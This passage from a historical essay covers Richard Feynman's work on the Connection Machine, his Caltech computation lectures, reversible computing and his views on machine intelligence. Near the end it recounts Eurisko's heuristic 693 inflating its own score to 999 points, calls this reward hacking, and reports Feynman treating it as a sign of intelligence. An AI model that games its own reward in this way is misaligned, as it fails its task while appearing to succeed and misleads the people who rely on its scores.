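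Feynman was proudest of the part of the Hopfield program that computed logarithms. According to Hillis, Feynman had invented the method at Los Alamos. The method writes a number between 1 and 2 as a product of factors of the form 1 + 1/2^k, such as 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/4 and 1 + 1/8. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the machine only has to look up the factors' logarithms in a short table and add them.

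To find the natural logarithm of 1.3, the algorithm starts with a product of 1 and tries the factors from largest to smallest, keeping each one that doesn't take the product above 1.3.

| Factor tried | Product | Keep it? | Logarithm to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1/2 | 1.5000 | No | |
| 1 + 1/4 | 1.2500 | Yes | 0.2231 |
| 1 + 1/8 | 1.4063 | No | |
| 1 + 1/16 | 1.3281 | No | |
| 1 + 1/32 | 1.2891 | Yes | 0.0308 |
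| 1 + 1/64 | 1.3092 | No | |
| 1 + 1/128 | 1.2991 | Yes | 0.0078 |

The total is 0.2617, and the true value is 0.2624. The next factor that fits is 1 + 1/2048, which brings the total to 0.2622.

Multiplying a binary number by 1 + 1/4 means adding a copy of it shifted two places to the right. One-bit processors could do this easily, and all of them could share one table. Hillis says the whole computation took less time than a division. He also says that each number can be written as a product of this kind in only one way, but that is true only if one always takes the largest factor that fits. For example, 1.5 is itself one of the factors, yet (1 + 1/4)(1 + 1/8)(1 + 1/16)(1 + 1/256) comes to 1.49998, and multiplying by smaller factors brings it as close to 1.5 as one likes.

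Feynman's third program was for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the gluons that hold them together inside protons. Physicists can calculate the proton's mass from this theory using a version of Feynman's path integral. They replace space and time with a four-dimensional lattice and put a matrix, a small table of numbers, on each link between neighbouring points. Then they add up the contributions from a large sample of the possible sets of matrices. For each set, the computer must multiply the matrices around every small loop in the lattice. Doubling the lattice's length in all four directions produces 16 times as many loops, but the Connection Machine can work on them all at once. A lattice with 16 points in each direction has 65,536 points, one for each processor in the CM-1.

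The company had assumed that its machine would be bad at this sort of work because the processors had no floating-point hardware, the circuits that scientific computers use for arithmetic on very large and very small numbers. The processors could do such arithmetic one bit at a time, but doubling the number of digits made a multiplication take about four times as long.

Feynman tested the assumption. BASIC was the only programming language he knew well, so he invented a parallel version of it, wrote a chromodynamics program in it, and worked through the program by hand to estimate how long it would take to run. He found that the Connection Machine would be faster than a computer that Caltech was building specially for chromodynamics. "That machine of yours can actually do something useful," he told Hillis. Feynman made this estimate on paper before the machine first ran in 1985, and Hillis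 gives no figures for it. In the 2008 interview, Hillis remembered suggesting chromodynamics himself on the first day, and said Feynman had called that idea baloney.

From then on, Feynman pushed the company towards numerical work. He saw early on that the machine could do it, but customers made the company build for it. Standage (2001), in *Rethinking Machines*, gives him too much credit by saying his insight led to the next model, the CM-2, which had 2,048 extra processors for floating-point arithmetic. Two years after Feynman's estimate, Hillis still named the retrieval of commonsense knowledge in his thesis as a main motivation for the machine, and he warned that extra hardware was expensive when every processor needed it. Hillis, who used to say that God doesn't use floating point, told Hendrie that the market for artificial intelligence had turned out to consist of one machine, for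 himself, while the people with money wanted floating point.

### Fluids made of ball bearings

The physicist Stephen Wolfram also consulted for the company. In 1984 he suggested using cellular automata to simulate fluids, with one processor for each cell. On a square grid, things move differently along the axes than diagonally, a problem Feynman's lattice for the speed of light also had. Researchers had recently shown that, in two dimensions, a grid of hexagons with simple rules avoids this problem on a large scale. Wolfram ran such a simulation on the Connection Machine and made a film of turbulent flow. According to Hillis, it excited everyone about simulating physics, especially Feynman, and they began planning to add floating-point hardware.

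Feynman had his own idea for removing the preferred directions by connecting the cells at random, so that waves would travel at the same average speed in every direction, but he couldn't make it work. He was more helpful in explaining the method to visitors, who lost interest when the staff talked about "state transition diagrams". He told the staff to start from the fact that sand, water and ball bearings all flow in much the same way. They could then say that the company had used this fact to invent an imaginary ball bearing that was easy to simulate, because it could move at only one speed and in only six directions. The explanation annoyed the experts because it left out all the difficulties they had overcome.

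In *A Short Talk about Richard Feynman*, Wolfram (2005) remembers an afternoon in Boston, probably in the summer of 1985, when the two of them crawled around the floor with metre rules, measuring a huge printout of rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces a very complicated pattern from a single black cell. Feynman tried to analyse it with calculus, and he and Carl also tried with a computer, before he telephoned Wolfram to say he couldn't work it out. Wolfram kept urging him to use computers for their joint work, but Feynman usually calculated by hand. This matches Hillis's picture of him in the woods with the router diagrams. Wolfram doesn't mention the router, the logarithms or chromodynamics. The omission means little in a short talk about a friendship, but it leaves Hillis as the source for those details.

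### What the customers did with it

Feynman worked at the company on and off for five years, on problems that ranged from protein folding to reading insurance forms. His last project with Hillis was on evolution. Hillis had simulated evolving populations and found that their fitness improved in sudden leaps. Together they described the populations with equations for smoothly changing probabilities, the same approach Feynman had taken with the router. Hillis then discovered that the first few pages of a book by the biologist Motoo Kimura already covered their results. Feynman was delighted that they had got it right.

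Early customers included the National Security Agency and Lockheed, which used the machine to help design stealth aircraft. Oil companies later became some of the most important customers because they had huge amounts of seismic data to process. Standage also lists NASA, American Express and Los Alamos. Most of the work was scientific and engineering simulation. The company sold a few machines for neural networks and computer vision, but Hillis told Hendrie that artificial intelligence was never a significant part of the market.

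Cray, the main competitor, made supercomputers with one or two very powerful processors. Customers had to rewrite their Cray programs for the Connection Machine. Hillis said this could make a program 1,000 times faster, but the person who had written it had often left. Wolfram thought the managers were heading for failure and said so loudly. Feynman told him to let them run their own company.

The last major model, the CM-5, used standard microprocessors. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992), which Carl Feynman co-wrote, describes its communications. By then other manufacturers could also build supercomputers from large numbers of off-the-shelf chips, and Standage argues that Thinking Machines helped put itself out of business by proving the idea worked. Hillis told Thiel he had been a bad businessman. He left in 1994, and the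 company broke up. Sun Microsystems eventually bought the hardware business, and Oracle bought the data-analysis software business.

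## What did Feynman teach and say about computers and machine intelligence?

During his years with Thinking Machines, Feynman also taught a course on computing at Caltech. It began in the autumn of 1981, a few months after the Endicott House conference, under the title "The Physics of Computation". He taught it with John Hopfield, the inventor of the Hopfield network, and Carver Mead, an expert on designing chips with very large numbers of transistors.

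In the first year, Feynman was in hospital with cancer, and Hopfield later called the course "a disaster". Mead remembered it more kindly, but according to Hey, both men agreed that it left many students mystified. Feynman was well enough to lecture in the second year, though Mead was away for much of it. A handout from that year starts with the basics of computation and information theory, then moves on to the limits that physics places on computers. The three teachers decided that they had enough material for three courses, and each then taught his own.

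In the autumn of 1983 Feynman started his own course, "Potentialities and Limitations of Computing Machines". Gerald Sussman, an artificial intelligence researcher who had co-written a programming textbook that Feynman enjoyed, was visiting from MIT. Sussman agreed to help him develop the course if Feynman would have lunch with him after the lectures. Eric Mjolsness, Hopfield's doctoral student and a teaching assistant on the course, often joined them. Hey says Sussman had come to Caltech to work on astrophysics. Mjolsness (2022), in *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, remembers a second purpose for the visit, saying that Marvin Minsky had recommended Sussman as someone who could discuss artificial intelligence with Feynman.

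Sussman lectured on hardware, programming and artificial intelligence, and he started building the Digital Orrery, a computer designed only to calculate the orbits of planets. Feynman spent a lot of time that year helping him understand how small numerical errors build up over a very long simulation.

### How the lectures became a book

Caltech taped the lectures in 1984–85 and 1985–86, and Mjolsness worked the tape recorder for many of them. In November 1987 Feynman's secretary, Helen Tuck, telephoned Hey in England to say Feynman wanted his help writing them up. Hey, a former Caltech physicist who had moved into computer science, discussed the project with Feynman in January 1988, but Feynman died the next month, before they could go through the contents in detail. Hey and his co-editor, R. W. Allen, reconstructed the lectures from the tapes and Feynman's notebooks. The *Feynman Lectures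 on Computation* came out in September 1996.

The book covers what computers can and cannot compute, information theory, reversible computing, the heat that computing produces, and quantum computers. Feynman explained the limits of computation through a detailed study of Turing machines. He urged students to try a problem themselves before looking up how the experts had solved it. He left out some standard subjects, such as programming languages and operating systems.

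The book also leaves out the guest lectures, on what Feynman called "advanced applications". Minsky and the IBM physicist Charles Bennett were among the speakers over the years, and parallel computing was one of the topics. Hey thought the book did not do the course justice in this respect. He later edited a companion volume, *Feynman and computation* (1999), with pieces by Hopfield, Mead and Sussman. According to its Apple Books page, the 2023 edition of *Feynman Lectures on Computation* adds a chapter by Mjolsness on Feynman's interest in artificial intelligence.

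### A gate that undoes itself

Feynman learned much of what he first knew about reversible computing from Bennett. He explained it briefly in *The Computing Machines in the Future*, a lecture at Gakushuin University in Tokyo on August 9, 1985, in memory of the physicist Yoshio Nishina.

NAND gates alone are enough to build an ordinary computer. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the output is 1, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nothing in the gate shows which. The gate has lost information, so it can't run backwards. Losing information also releases heat. Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least about 0.7 kT of heat, where kT is a measure of the energy of random thermal motion at temperature T.

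Bennett and Fredkin independently discovered that a computer can use gates that lose no information. Feynman's example is a gate with three wires, A, B and C. A and B pass through unchanged, and C flips only when A and B are both 1. The table shows the outputs when C starts as 1.

| A | B | C at the start | C after one gate | C after a second gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
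| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After one gate, C holds the NAND of A and B. The new gate can therefore do everything a NAND gate can, but it leaves A and B unchanged, so the inputs can be recovered. A second identical gate flips C back in the cases where the first one flipped it, which restores the starting values whether C started as 0 or 1. Physicists now call this the Toffoli gate, after Tommaso Toffoli of Fredkin's group.

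A computer made of reversible gates can work even if random thermal motion sometimes pushes a gate backwards, as it will in a very small machine. The push only undoes the last step, which the machine can then do again. With NAND gates it would ruin the calculation, because the machine couldn't recover the earlier values. Feynman compared the computer to a particle in a gas. The atoms around it knock it back and forth, but a slight pull in one direction makes it drift that way.

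The pull uses energy, and a weaker pull uses less. If it uses 0.1 kT per step, about 210 of every 400 steps the machine takes will go forward and 190 backward, for a net gain of 20 steps. If it uses half as much, the split is about 205 to 195 and the net gain is only 10, so the calculation takes twice as long. Energy multiplied by time stays constant, so a user willing to wait long enough can make the energy loss as small as he likes.

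Feynman pointed out that ordinary chips could also save energy by running more slowly. Switching a transistor is like filling a tank, and engineers were pouring the water in from a height. Raising the supply gradually, so that it stays just above the water level, wastes much less energy but takes longer. A computer that took three times as long could use a third of the energy, and so give off a ninth as much heat per second.

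One listener in Tokyo was pessimistic about such slow machines, and Feynman largely agreed. The transistors of 1985 used a billion to ten billion kT each time they switched, but according to Feynman, ordinary irreversible ones could work well at 80 kT. A computer with a billion transistors, each switching ten billion times a second for thirty years, would switch 10^28 times. The printed lecture gives the chance that heat reverses any one switch as e^-80, or 10^-43. The correct value of e^-80 is about 10^-35, but even then the computer would almost certainly run for the thirty years without an error. Engineers could therefore cut energy use at least ten-million-fold before they needed reversible gates. Feynman thought that in practice they might never need them, but he was interested in how far one could go in principle. He also used reversible gates in his design for a quantum computer, where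 every step had to be reversible.

### Faces, chess and Go

Feynman had been comparing computers with brains since at least 1959. That year, in "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society about making things very small, he noted that he could recognise a face at once, even if the light or distance had changed. No computer could do this, or even tell as quickly that a picture showed a man. He thought this was because the brain had far more elements than any computer. If computers had millions of times as many elements, he said, they could make judgements and use their experience to choose a better method than the one people had given them.

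Feynman touched on machine intelligence briefly in his 1981 talk, in his remark about how badly people understood language. He said more about it in his 1985 Tokyo lecture, mostly when answering questions. He began that lecture by listing important developments he would not discuss, including the effort to build smarter machines that would be easier to use. People often called this artificial intelligence, but he disliked the name and said, "Perhaps the unintelligent machines can do even better than the intelligent ones."

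Someone asked Feynman whether his computers had anything in common with the brain. He saw a rough likeness, because nerve cells switch each other on much as the parts of a computer do. But nerve cells are much slower than transistors, and each one connects to about a thousand others, while a transistor connects to two or three. He warned that when an engineer builds a machine based on his own theory of the brain, the machine may work very well and still reveal nothing about how the brain works. He also said that the engineer doesn't need to know how the brain works, just as people built aeroplanes without understanding how birds flap their wings and cars without studying the legs of a cheetah.

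Feynman thought pattern recognition was the problem most worth solving, and said it was perhaps more important than anything in his lecture. He said chess programs could already beat almost everybody in the room by looking at millions of possible moves, while a human master looks at only thirty or forty positions because he recognises patterns. In Go, each position offers so many possible moves that programs couldn't search far ahead, so they played badly. Feynman told his listeners to build a machine that could play Go well.

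In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used neural networks to pick promising moves and judge positions, so it had to search far fewer possibilities. Feynman had correctly identified the missing ability, although he didn't say in Tokyo how a machine might acquire it.

### The answers of September 1985

Seven weeks later, Feynman answered two questions about machine intelligence after a popular lecture on how computers work. Veisdal (2019), in *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the lecture to September 26, 1985, but doesn't say where it took place. It was almost certainly at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre at Big Sur on the California coast, though the evidence for the exact date is weaker than the evidence for the place. The recording is titled "Computers from the Inside Out" (*Computers from the Inside Out by Richard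 Feynman*, 2012), and Simon Fraser University's list *Video Tapes* describes the tape of that name as coming from workshops at Esalen. The sales description of Feynman's *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop* says that he gave workshops there every year from 1983 to 1986.

In the lecture, Feynman described a computer as a filing system. One viewer recalls in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture* that Feynman imagined a filing clerk who becomes dumber and faster until an electronic circuit can do the job.

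The first questioner asked whether a machine would ever think like a human being and be more intelligent than one. Feynman said no to the first part, for the reason he had given in Tokyo. Engineers build the most efficient machine they can from the materials they have, which are different from nerves. Computers already did arithmetic differently from people and much better, and making them do it the human way would be "going backwards."

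Feynman said one had to define intelligence before answering whether machines would be more intelligent than humans. He expected computers to beat every human at chess some day, which happened in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He also thought people held machines to an unfair standard. When a machine beat them at chess, they asked how it would do against the masters, even though most humans could not play at that level.

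Recognising people was still much harder for machines. Feynman said that you can recognise Jack from a distance by the back of his head, but storing many pictures of Jack in a computer doesn't solve the problem, because the light, the distance and the tilt of his head will be different next time. In 1959 he had blamed the small number of elements in computers, but now he said that even with large machines nobody could find a definite procedure that worked at a reasonable speed. Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* notes that machine learning has since changed this.

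The second question was whether computers could discover new ideas by themselves. According to *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a transcript that an AI program tidied up, Feynman replied that it was very hard to name anything precise that people can do but a computer never will. Some people therefore ask whether the machine will feel good while it works, or understand what it is doing, which he compared to asking whether it will be able to scratch the lice out of its hair.

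His main example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat had given it heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "try extreme cases", and it could also invent new ones. He entered it in a Californian championship for a war game in which each player designs a navy on a fixed budget. As Feynman told the story, the program won the first year with a single enormous battleship. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again with 100,000 tiny boats, each carrying one gun. They didn't let Lenat play a third time.

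The program gave each heuristic a score, raised that score when the heuristic helped to produce a better navy, and tried the heuristics with the highest scores first. One morning Lenat found that heuristic number 693, a rule for assigning points, had reached 999 points out of 1,000 because it always assigned them to itself.

Researchers now call it reward hacking when a program finds a way to raise its score instead of doing its task well. Feynman saw this behavior as a sign of intelligence, because an intelligent machine would find "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". He concluded that "we are getting close to intelligent machines", but that they were showing the weaknesses that inevitably come with intelligence.

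He did not present these weaknesses as a danger. He didn't discuss any threat from intelligent machines in his September answers or the Tokyo lecture, and Mjolsness doesn't recall him raising one. Nobody asked him about it on either occasion, so his silence isn't evidence that he thought such machines would be safe. Another viewer, in a comment collected by HN Theater, says the September lecture touched on "Big Brother", but that concerns governments using computers to collect information about people.

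### The machine he wanted to train

According to Mjolsness, Feynman had a private plan for building an intelligent machine himself. He wanted to train a neural network until it could see and use language. He imagined it as a person and called it "she". Like a baby, she would learn one skill after another, while devoted scientists gave her the right tasks in the right order. The details were sketchy, and Feynman never had time to carry out the plan.

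Sussman thought Feynman's plan was naive. He worked on symbolic artificial intelligence, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling facts and concepts, and the plan sounded to him like ideas from around 1960 that had come to nothing.

He had a reasonable case. The best-known early networks had a single layer of adjustable connections, and Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had shown in their book *Perceptrons* how little such networks could do. For example, a single unit can't detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Like a unit in Hopfield's network, it switches on when its total input is high enough. Each connection must be strong enough for its input to switch the unit on alone, so both inputs together will also switch it on, when it should stay off. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, if someone can find the right strengths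 for all the connections.

Feynman replied that Sussman's "problem is he knows too much". He meant that Sussman knew current research too well to see that progress would come from a completely different direction. This criticized Sussman but didn't answer his objection. But Sussman couldn't settle the matter by pointing to the successes of symbolic artificial intelligence, because confidence in that field and funding for it were falling. Mjolsness says the two men gave these opinions of each other only when the younger scientists at lunch kept asking.

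Hopfield found it curious that Feynman was not interested in building models of the brain, although Hey adds that many stories show Feynman was curious about how it worked. Hopfield's recollection is compatible with the plan, because a model of the brain is meant to explain the brain, while Feynman wanted a machine that could see and talk, and he had said in Tokyo that such a machine did not have to imitate nature. Still, the evidence for the plan is thin. Feynman's work on the Hopfield network for the Connection Machine shows that he took neural networks seriously, but he didn't mention them in Tokyo or in the September answers, even when talking about faces. The account of the plan comes from Mjolsness, who was training in neural networks under Hopfield at the time. He wrote it in 2021, knowing how the argument had turned out, and he warns that his memory is fallible.

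Neural networks did turn out to be the right approach. Researchers learned to train networks with many layers by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. The program then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. With far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1985, researchers used this method to build networks that could recognise images and write readable text. Mjolsness concludes that such networks have essentially achieved Feynman's goals, as far as Feynman spelled them out. The leading models of 2026 are neural networks that handle both images and language.

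Feynman's idea of a planned sequence of lessons has held up less well. It resembles transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task uses what it has learned as a starting point for the next. But Mjolsness suspects that the choice of tasks matters more than their order, and that training on many of them together may work as well. Large language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text that nobody has arranged into lessons. Their developers then train them in further stages, for instance to follow instructions, which is closer to what Feynman had in mind.

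Sussman's approach has also survived, especially in mathematics. Mjolsness suggested that symbolic methods might return if they incorporated machine learning, citing computer proofs as an example. Neural networks now write mathematical proofs, and symbolic programs check every step.
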